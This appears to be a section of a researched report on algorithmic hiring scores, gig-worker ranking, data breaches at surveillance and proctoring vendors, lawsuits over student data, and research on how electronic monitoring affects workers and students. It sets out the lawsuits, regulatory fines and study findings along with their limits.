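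Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) notes a further allegation that the platform labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert". Applicants who don't know about such a label can't dispute it.

### Is a score a consumer report?

The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that regulates companies which compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. They therefore don't have to prove that the software is biased. When the bill was before Congress, Senator William Proxmire described a company with files on 45 million people, including details of their drinking and adultery that it had collected mostly from neighbours.

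Under the Act, an employer must tell an applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and must get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a chance to correct mistakes. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency and that its scores are consumer reports. If the plaintiffs are right, applicants could ask to see what Eightfold holds about them. The Act provides for damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, and a similar California law provides for at least $10,000. A case with many applicants could therefore become as expensive as the fingerprint lawsuits in Illinois.

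Eightfold moved the case to federal court, where it accused the plaintiffs of giving "a distorted account" of its platform and the law (MLex, *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court*, 2026). It then asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and that the Act doesn't cover the analysis of information that applicants themselves provide (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). Polenberg's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) similarly describes software vendors as tool builders, and argues that legislators should decide whether to regulate them.

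Whether Eightfold is a reporting agency depends largely on where its data come from. A spreadsheet's maker doesn't become a reporting agency when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort CVs. Eightfold would look more like one if it added information from elsewhere to an applicant's file. The plaintiffs have fairly good evidence that it does, because they cite a privacy policy under which it takes professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. Their claim that it used Kistler's location, device activity and social media is weaker, since they make it only "upon information and belief".

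A harder case would be a model that is given only an applicant's CV but was trained on data about millions of other people's careers. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance that a company could fall under the Act just by collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm. The government withdrew the guidance in 2025. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) points out that this didn't change the Act itself, which the court must now interpret.

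Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on 4 August 2026 and had not ruled by early September. Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". The plaintiffs' claims about how their own applications were handled have not been proven.

In another Californian case, *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that applicant scoring is discriminatory. In June 2026 a federal judge let one applicant pursue a claim that Workday's software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability, because people often have gaps after medical leave. Such scoring could count an absence against a worker who applies to other employers, even if no manager recorded its cause. According to Epstein Becker Green, a magistrate judge in the same case held that some of the bias tests Workday ran at its lawyers' direction may be confidential,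 but the underlying data on the tools' performance are not. Applicants may therefore have to repeat the analysis themselves.

Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. Someone like Kistler would learn from the notice that software was involved, but she wouldn't gain the right she seeks under the federal law to a copy of her score. In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to this kind of recruitment software.

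### Foodinho's riders

A score can still determine how much work people get after a company takes them on. Foodinho, which runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy, ranked its riders by an "excellence" score and let those with higher scores book shifts earlier. Another automated system assigned orders during each shift.

The Garante opened its investigation after Sebastian Galassi, a 26-year-old rider, died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. After his death, the platform sent a message saying it had deactivated his account because he had not complied with its terms. The Garante had the financial police inspect the company in December 2022 and again in early 2023 (Garante Privacy, 2024). A further inspection followed in July 2023, after someone reported how the app handled riders' data.

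On 13 November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho €5 million over its handling of more than 35,000 riders' data. The company had made automated decisions about riders without the safeguards the GDPR requires, such as a way for them to have a person review a decision. It had also used face recognition to check their identities without a valid legal basis, and had sent their locations to other companies, even when the app was running in the background. The Garante had already fined the company €2.6 million in 2021 over the way its algorithms managed riders.

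A booking system based on scores can reinforce its own results, like the visits in Pasco County. Suppose a platform rewards riders for working at busy times, and a rider misses a week because she is ill. Her score falls, so colleagues book the Friday evening shifts before she can. She works quieter hours, completes fewer orders and has less chance to recover her score. A human reviewer could see that the decline began with an illness and restore her place, but only if the platform gives the reviewer that information and the authority to act on it.

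The Garante ordered Foodinho to stop processing riders' biometric data and to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks an account. It also required the company to have trained staff review automated decisions and to prevent customers' ratings from having discriminatory effects on riders.

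## Leaks and reuse of collected data

The face images, recordings and scores that a school or employer stores can be leaked or used for purposes other than the original one. Weak security may give outsiders access, or the company that holds the data may use them to develop products, train AI or make money in some other way. Vancouver's schools released pupils' writing to reporters by mistake, but most of the larger cases involve a supplier.

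### Why one supplier's failure spreads

Most schools and employers rent these systems from a vendor that keeps many customers' data in one online service. To help those customers, some of the vendor's support staff have accounts that can open almost anything in the service, and an intruder who takes over one of these accounts gets the same access.

Suppose 1,000 schools each store their own pupils' data, and each has a 1% chance of a breach in a given year. On average, ten schools are breached each year. If all 1,000 instead store their data with one vendor that has the same 1% chance, the average is still ten schools a year, but all 1,000 are breached together about once a century.

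Centralising data therefore doesn't automatically expose more people. A good vendor may protect data better than a school with one part-time technician. But a thief gains far more by breaking into the vendor, so more thieves will try. If that raises the vendor's annual risk to 3%, the average number of schools exposed each year triples to 30.

### Verkada's cameras

The Californian company Verkada sells internet-connected cameras to more than 26,000 organisations, including offices, warehouses and schools, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Penalizes Cloud-Based Physical Security Company for Data Security and CAN-SPAM Violations* (2024). Customers can watch live and stored footage from anywhere. They can also match faces using a "people analytics" tool, according to ID Tech Wire.

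In March 2021 hackers broke into a Verkada customer support server and gained administrator access to the platform customers use to view their cameras. This let them open the live feeds of about 150,000 cameras, including some in schools, prisons and psychiatric hospitals, according to Daily Security Review's *Verkada to Pay $2.95 Million for Security Failures Leading to Breaches*. The FTC says they could also access audio recordings and customers' Wi-Fi credentials. The hackers revealed the breach themselves through Bloomberg News.

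Verkada's figure is much smaller. The company found no evidence that the hackers had accessed more than some of the cameras belonging to 97 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage*. Both figures can be right, because the hackers could have had access to many feeds that they never viewed. They also copied several gigabytes of footage. Neither figure is a count of the people filmed, and one camera in a school corridor may film hundreds of pupils a day.

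In 2024, after a referral from the FTC, the US Department of Justice filed a complaint alleging that Verkada had failed to require unique and complex passwords, encrypt customer data adequately or secure its network, while advertising "best-in-class data security tools". An earlier intruder had installed malware in December 2020, and Verkada took three weeks to notice.

Verkada settled, so no court decided whether these allegations were true. It agreed to set up a security programme with outside audits. JD Supra's *Camera Company Will Pay $2.95 Million to Settle Security Claims* lists multi-factor login, annual tests and yearly certifications to the regulator for 20 years among the terms. The settlement's entire $2.95 million penalty was for marketing emails that broke the law on spam, not for the security failures, although many headlines linked it to the breach.

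### ProctorU's old accounts

In 2020 hackers published a database from ProctorU, which supervises remote exams for universities. Have I Been Pwned, a website that tracks breaches, counted about 444,000 accounts with names, email and home addresses, phone numbers and scrambled passwords. The site doesn't list exam videos or identity documents among the leaked data. ProctorU said it had disabled the server involved and was investigating.

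The University of Sydney, which had started using ProctorU only that year, said the records appeared to be from people who had registered in or before 2014. If so, ProctorU had kept their details for about six years, long after most of them needed the account.

### Interview recordings at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, and uses AI to interview them. In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor and many other companies through LiteLLM, a free software library for connecting programs to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had planted code in the library that collected login credentials (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). LiteLLM is also a central supplier, but it supplies code and doesn't store its users' data.

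Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The company is offering affected experts two years of free credit monitoring. Mercor (2026) says that the breach affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it has no evidence of fraud.

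It is less certain what the thieves took. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data and published two videos that appeared to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI. Law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* describes a complaint, based on public reports, that alleges the theft of about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks (including interview recordings and government documents), 211 gigabytes of candidate records, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. The total roughly matches Lapsus$'s claim, but this is weak confirmation because the reports may rely on the gang's own figures. Mercor has not publicly confirmed the theft of interview videos or identity documents.

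Plaintiffs in one lawsuit estimate that the breach affected more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. That would be about 0.8% of Mercor's experts, which is compatible with the company's description of a "very limited subset".

If the thieves do have the videos, credit monitoring will help only partly. It can warn an expert about a loan application in her name, but not about someone using ten minutes of her face and voice, with a copy of her passport, to imitate her on a video call.

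### Records left open

The next two cases are exposures. Researchers found that outsiders could reach the data, but nobody has shown that a thief did.

WorkComposer is a productivity tracker that logs keystrokes and takes a screenshot every few minutes. In 2025 researchers at the news site Cybernews found more than 21 million of its screenshots in online storage that anyone could open. Security Boulevard's *200,000 Workers’ PII at Risk in WorkComposer S3 SNAFU* (2025) quotes the researchers' estimate that over 200,000 people used the app. Cluley's *21 million employee screenshots leaked in bossware breach blunder* (2025) reports that the storage had no password or encryption and also revealed usernames and device details.

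The screenshots showed whatever was on the worker's screen, including emails, chats and passwords, so the leak may have exposed the passwords of employers that bought the app to watch for suspicious behaviour. Tom's Guide's *More than 21 million employee screenshots leaked from WorkComposer workplace surveillance app* reports that new screenshots appeared in real time and that the company closed off access after Cybernews contacted it.

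The number of workers shown in the screenshots is unclear. If the 21 million screenshots were spread evenly over 200,000 users, each user would have 105, or about one working day's worth at one screenshot every five minutes. The storage may instead have held months of screenshots from a much smaller group.

Many McDonald's restaurants screen job applicants on the website McHire through Olivia, a chatbot made by Paradox.ai. In the summer of 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in through the site's page for Paradox.ai staff, using "123456" as both the username and password. SecurityWeek reports that this worked because the company had never removed a test account. The login gave them administrator access to a fictional restaurant.

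A second mistake exposed real applicants' data. The site numbered each application, and the server didn't check whether users were entitled to see the ones they requested. Someone looking at application 1,000 could change the number to 999 and read a stranger's. The researchers could have reached 64 million records this way, with names, home addresses, phone numbers and personality tests, according to Communications of the ACM.

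McDonald's said that the researchers had viewed only five records and that Paradox.ai had fixed the problem the same day. The 64 million figure therefore counts the records an attacker could have taken, and it may overstate the number of people, since someone who applied to three restaurants might have three records. Paradox.ai said the lapse did not affect its other customers' systems, but Krebs on Security (2025) questioned whether it was isolated, citing separate breaches that involved the company's employees in Vietnam.

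An exposure can be as harmful as a confirmed theft, because the company may be unable to tell whether anyone else accessed the data before the exposure was discovered. Online storage often doesn't record who opens a file unless the company using it turns that feature on. Even a leaked name and phone number could put a job applicant at risk. A fraudster who knows that a teenager has just applied to McDonald's can pose as the restaurant and ask for her bank details, supposedly to pay her wages.

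### When the supplier reuses the data

A supplier can reuse data without a security failure, and its contract may allow this. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Whether a new use is compatible depends partly on what people would reasonably expect. A student expects her university to check her exam recording for cheating, but she probably doesn't expect the software company to study it to improve its product, as Respondus did with recordings from McMaster.

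Training AI on the data also makes reuse hard to undo. A company can easily delete an interview recording, but that doesn't remove the recording's influence on a model already trained on it, which may require retraining the model. Meta's plan to train AI on its employees' keystrokes raised the same problem.

Mercor is in dispute over both its data breach and its alleged reuse of data. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits allege that it trained AI on interview recordings without adequately telling people, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor denies this and calls the claims speculative.

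In a proposed class action, four pupils at public schools in Spokane, Washington, allege that Microsoft used its partnerships with schools to collect large amounts of pupils' personal data and profit from it, in breach of state and federal law (Law360's *Microsoft Harvests K-12 Student Data, Class Action Claims*). The products involved include Microsoft 365, which pupils use to write and send email, and Minecraft Education, a classroom version of the video game.

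Microsoft asked the Washington state court to dismiss the case. It argues that federal law overrides some of the claims and that the pupils had no reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Students' Data-Mining Allegations Fall Short*. The Lawrence school district made a similar argument about Gaggle's scans, but it is less convincing from a supplier, because a pupil may accept that her teacher can read an essay on a school account without expecting a company to profit from it. In September 2026, Microsoft committed to new AI privacy rules for students, according to Gecker's *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*, but that commitment covers future conduct and doesn't settle what the company did before.

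Such cases are hard to win. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed a similar case against Renaissance Learning, another education technology company, because the plaintiffs had not pleaded their claims adequately (Bloomberg Government's *Renaissance Learning Beats Suit Over Collection of Student Data* (2026)). Families know which programs a child used, but they can rarely see what the supplier did with the data after collecting it.

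Google has faced several suits of this kind. In one, filed in April 2025, parents alleged that it had secretly harvested information on tens of millions of schoolchildren through trackers in school Chromebooks and in Workspace for Education, its classroom software (Atkins, *Google Accused Of Secretly Harvesting Student School Data*, 2025). Google replied that it didn't need parents' consent because it had the schools' consent (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data*, 2025). If courts accept this argument, parents who object can only try to persuade the school.

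Google also argued that the federal law on children's online privacy overrides the parents' state claims. In an earlier case, a judge accepted this argument and dismissed a BIPA claim about biometric data from school Chromebooks, but found that Google might have broken an Illinois law on student data (IAPP's *Google may still face penalties after BIPA violation claims dismissed* (2022)).

On 1 December 2026, parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Texas over Gemini, its AI model. They are asking for an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, not for money (ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026)). Failing that, they want measures such as verifiable parental consent before a school can switch Gemini on (Faisal's *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (2026)). Their ten legal claims include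 invasion of privacy, negligence and defective design. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), an announcement by some of the parents' lawyers, alleges privacy harms but doesn't list the data that Google collected.

Google said that it would review the claims, that its tools are "designed to support classroom learning" and that schools control the technology in their classrooms. Schools can keep Gemini off, but less than a month earlier Google had announced that pupils would lose access to its search engine unless their school system opted in to AI. The parents' allegations are untested, and so far the suit is better evidence of a dispute over compulsory AI than of data misuse. Even if the parents win, removing Gemini wouldn't necessarily delete the data Google already holds.

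### Storing less data in fewer places

Deleting data sooner limits what a thief can find. If a system adds r records a day and deletes them after T days, an intruder who stays for d days can copy at most

r × (T + d)

records. Take an employer with 1,000 workers whose software makes 96 screenshots of each worker a day. If it keeps them for 230 working days, it holds about 22 million, slightly more than WorkComposer exposed. If it keeps them for five, it holds 480,000, and an intruder who stays for five working days could copy 960,000.

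Deleting recordings quickly does not stop someone from watching live, as the hackers could with Verkada's cameras. It can also hurt the people recorded, such as a student accused of cheating who needs the video to clear herself. A university could delete most recordings within days and keep only those in dispute.

If the device that records video or sound also analyzes it, the vendor may never receive the recording. For example, exam software could check on a student's laptop that the same person is still present, and send the university only a yes or no. The vendor would then have no video to leak or train on. But nobody could review the video when the software made a mistake, and a later update could start uploading it. On-device processing also doesn't rule out hacking, since the vape sensors in American schools that could be hacked processed sound this way.

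Encryption offers similar protection if only the school holds the key. An intruder in the vendor's support system would then find unreadable footage, but the vendor couldn't run face matching on its own servers either. Keeping data on separate systems also works. Mercor says the breach had little effect on its customers because many of them work on their own platforms.

The most effective measure for face and fingerprint checks is to keep no central database of templates. If each of a school's 1,200 pupils carries her template on a card instead, a thief who steals a card gets one template rather than all 1,200. But a school that issues cards could let pupils pay with the card alone, without a face or fingerprint check.

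## Measured effects of monitoring on students and workers

Lawsuits and press investigations mostly describe people whom monitoring hurt badly. Researchers use experiments, surveys and interviews to estimate its effect on typical workers and students. They have studied workers for decades but know much less about children.

### Stress and performance at work

Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, pooled 94 samples with about 23,500 people. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress.

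An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), covered 73 samples with 17,512 people. Across 21 samples that compared monitored people with unmonitored ones, the correlation (r) between monitoring and stress was 0.19, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

That sounds small, but it can affect many people. If the two groups are the same size, the gap between their averages, in standard deviations, is

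d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

which is about 0.39 for r = 0.19. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 workers are severely stressed before it starts monitoring. If stress follows a bell curve and monitoring raises everyone's by 0.39 standard deviations, the number rises to about 325.

A second meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), pooled 70 samples and found a weaker correlation with stress (0.11). In the same company, that would mean about 268 severely stressed workers. Job satisfaction was slightly lower under monitoring (−0.10). Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting the employer's resources, was slightly more common (0.09), though some employers may have started monitoring because staff were already misbehaving.

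Siegel and colleagues predicted, before collecting the data, that monitoring would improve performance, but they found a correlation of practically zero (−0.01). The 2020 version of the other meta-analysis found a small gain in performance on assigned tasks (0.11), but none in wider contributions to the workplace (−0.01). One explanation is that people put more effort into whatever their employer measures.

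Some workplace studies are more favourable to monitoring. In *The Invisible Eye?*, which includes data from call centres, workers whose employers assessed them more often did better on measures of call quality. This compares more and less frequent monitoring, so it doesn't show how they would have worked without any. More frequent assessments may also have brought more coaching.

Many of the experiments are little like a real job. Siegel and colleagues describe one in which undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. A student who does this badly doesn't lose her income, and Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably understate the effects on workers. The field studies have a different limitation, because many took place in call centres, where work is unusually standardised.

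### Why the purpose matters

Ravid and colleagues also compared monitoring for different purposes. The table shows their estimated correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "Attitudes" combines measures such as job satisfaction, commitment and a sense of fairness.

| Purpose of monitoring | Attitudes | Task performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal, loss prevention or profit | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.03) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.17) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.22) |
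| Training and development | 0.20 (−0.26 to 0.61) | Too few studies | No studies |
| Administration and safety | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) | 0.16 (−0.04 to 0.37) |
| None given | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07) | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.30) |

Attitudes were clearly worse when employers monitored people to judge their performance, and very slightly better when the purpose was administration or safety. The estimate for training is favorable, but it comes from only three studies and its interval includes a harmful effect.

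The 2020 data don't fully support Ravid and colleagues' conclusion that people find monitoring stressful whatever its characteristics. The interval for administrative and safety monitoring includes zero, and no study of monitoring for training had measured stress. An employer who records practice calls only to coach new staff can't tell from these figures whether the recording will make the staff more stressed.

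The largest effect in the 2020 analysis was that monitored people were more likely to feel their privacy had been invaded (an effect size of 0.34). But only four of the samples measured this, and the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64. Most researchers measured satisfaction or output instead.

Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where organisations monitored more transparently and less invasively. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research by Schlund and Zitek in which people viewed algorithmic surveillance more negatively than human surveillance. The paper suggests making the rules clear enough that people see the software as replacing human supervision, not adding to it. This would work only if the software really did replace it. If a warehouse worker is monitored by both an idle timer and a supervisor, knowing exactly how the timer works doesn't remove the extra monitoring.

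### Surveys and experiments on AI managers

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants with an AI manager did not differ significantly from those with a human manager in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or future commitment. But in the same study's survey, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

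People may dislike the idea of being monitored more than the experience. But the survey respondents may have been imagining an AI with power over their promotion or dismissal, while a Mechanical Turk worker can drop a task and pick another, so the experiment is better evidence about short online jobs than about permanent ones.

### Injuries, safety and job prospects

GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a September 2025 report by the US Congress's audit office, covers 122 studies and interviews with 11 organisations. Of the 36 studies on physical health, 13 found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury and four found that it increased the risk. The purpose of the monitoring seems to explain much of the difference. A wristband that detects unsafe movements can protect a construction worker, while a delivery target set without regard to traffic may push a driver to take risks.

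Researchers may test safety devices more often than they test productivity targets, so these counts don't mean that monitoring prevents injuries three times as often as it causes them. Some of the studies also show only that a device can detect a danger, such as steering wheel sensors that pick up signs of heart trouble, and not whether drivers then have fewer accidents.

The evidence on mental health is less favourable. Of 38 studies, two found that workers felt safer under monitoring meant to protect them, for instance from violence. Eight found that constant surveillance harmed mental health, and six found harm from a lack of openness. One reported higher rates of depression among gig workers whom platforms tracked constantly. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of Amazon warehouse workers, cites earlier research in which surveillance made women in gig work feel safer. The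 same job could have both effects, since a courier may feel safer if someone knows where she is at midnight but still resent having to explain each stop.

Five of the 26 studies on job prospects that GAO reviewed found negative effects for women, and two studies found them for older workers. Such effects can arise when an employer sets a productivity target by measuring an unrepresentative group. If nearly everyone in that group is under 40, an older worker may miss the target while working at a reasonable pace.

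### Hiding feelings from software

Interviews can reveal harms that a stress questionnaire misses. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), funded by the US National Science Foundation, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employers had used emotion-inferring software on them. The other nine imagined it added to the monitoring they already had, such as a security camera that could also detect moods. The interviewers avoided words like "surveillance" unless the participant used them first.

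Participants regarded the software as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers also found that workers may manage the feelings they display to look the way their employer expects or to keep their real feelings to themselves. A worker who smiles at the camera to hide a bad week is censoring herself, and the software measures a feeling she is faking.

Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues similarly found people expected either to conform to such software or refuse it, for example by quitting. They argue that some harms would remain even if the software became accurate and unbiased. The University of Michigan School of Information quotes a participant with several health conditions, who said knowing about the analysis would "ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

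Fifteen interviews can't establish how common these reactions are. Many of the answers are also predictions, and the Mechanical Turk experiment is a reason to treat predictions with caution. The answers from the six workers with direct experience are more informative, but these workers may differ from colleagues who never learned that their employer was using the software.

### Discipline and police contact at school

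The most recent large survey of American schools comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties online. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports online surveys, conducted between June and August 2025, of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, and of 806 teachers and 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12. CDT's position on surveillance may have influenced which questions it asked, but the group published its sample sizes and the wording of many of the answers.

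About 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school monitors students' online activity. Only 50% of parents said so, and another 25% weren't sure. This suggests that many parents, like the Oklahoma father who learned about Gaggle only when he asked about a laptop, don't know about the monitoring. Among teachers at schools that monitor, 39% said the monitoring continues outside school hours and 29% said it extends to students' personal devices.

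Students and teachers reported that monitoring had got students into trouble and led to contact with police, and in some cases with immigration enforcement. Laird and colleagues describe these consequences as still common, but mostly stable or slightly less frequent than a year earlier. Students whose schools monitor personal devices were more likely to report contact with police. Those schools may be stricter in other ways, so the monitoring may not be the cause.

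The survey's percentages don't measure a student's own risk, because the questions cover things that happened to the respondent or to another student at the school. If police question one student in a school of 1,000 and 300 students hear about it, 30% of the school could truthfully report a case, although it happened to only 0.1%.

The survey's chapter on monitoring gives no figure for self-censorship. It reports that students and parents are less comfortable with monitoring than its wide use might suggest, but an uncomfortable student may still write freely. A better test would compare what students search for and write before and after a school starts monitoring, though researchers would themselves have to monitor the students to do this.

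The comparison group is also small, because only 6% of the students, or about 62 people, said their school doesn't monitor them. A percentage from a group that size has a margin of error of up to about 12 points, so only large differences from monitored students would be detectable.

### Suicide alerts and long-term effects

RAND's *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), a preliminary study, examined how schools use suicide alerts and how the people involved perceive them. It found little evidence of either benefits or risks. School staff and health care providers told the researchers about successes, according to K-12 Dive. RAND warned that the algorithms can "compromise student privacy and perpetuate existing inequalities", as District Administration reports.

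Staff who receive alerts can describe the students an alert helped them reach, but they are unlikely to notice a student who has stopped writing about her feelings on a school account, because she produces no alert. Interviews with staff will therefore tend to capture the benefits of monitoring better than this harm. Interviews with students could correct some of the imbalance, especially if the students could answer without the school finding out.

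None of these studies follows children long enough to show how years of monitoring affect them. CDT has tracked monitoring since the 2021–22 school year, but students who were in ninth grade that year would normally have finished school by the summer of 2025. The surveys can show how schools have changed, but not whether those students became more guarded or more willing to accept surveillance at work. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly into adulthood, including some who attended schools with little monitoring.

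### How common monitoring is

Laird and colleagues also asked about other systems:

| Use of data or technology | Teachers who say their school does this | Parents concerned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which students may drop out or are ready for college | 61% | 56% |
| Detecting weapons at the entrance | 36% | 43% |
| Tracking students' location through phones, laptops or digital hall passes | 34% | 67% |
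| Cameras with face recognition | 33% | 48% |
| AI that collects biometric data to confirm identity | 22% | 69% |
| Predicting which students may commit crimes or violence | 20% | 68% |

Parents were least concerned about weapons detection, which fits evidence that people accept monitoring more readily when they think it protects someone. They were much more worried about crime prediction, although schools could also call that a safety measure.

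These figures are estimates of what teachers believe. A teacher may assume that a new camera recognises faces when it only records, or may not know that the office has switched the feature on. The 33% is also a share of teachers, not of schools, and the two can differ because large schools employ more teachers and may buy more equipment.

Data on workplace monitoring are poorer. The most recent representative survey of electronic monitoring that Siegel and colleagues could find in 2022 was from 2007, when about half of the American companies surveyed monitored their staff electronically. Roemmich and colleagues cite an industry forecast that half of US employers would use emotion AI to monitor employees' mental wellbeing by 2024.

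Official complaint records don't show how often US workers report harm from digital surveillance. The agencies that investigate discrimination, labour disputes and workplace safety told GAO that they don't track which claims involve it. An agency may investigate a worker's claim that software led to her being denied a promotion without recording it as a surveillance case.
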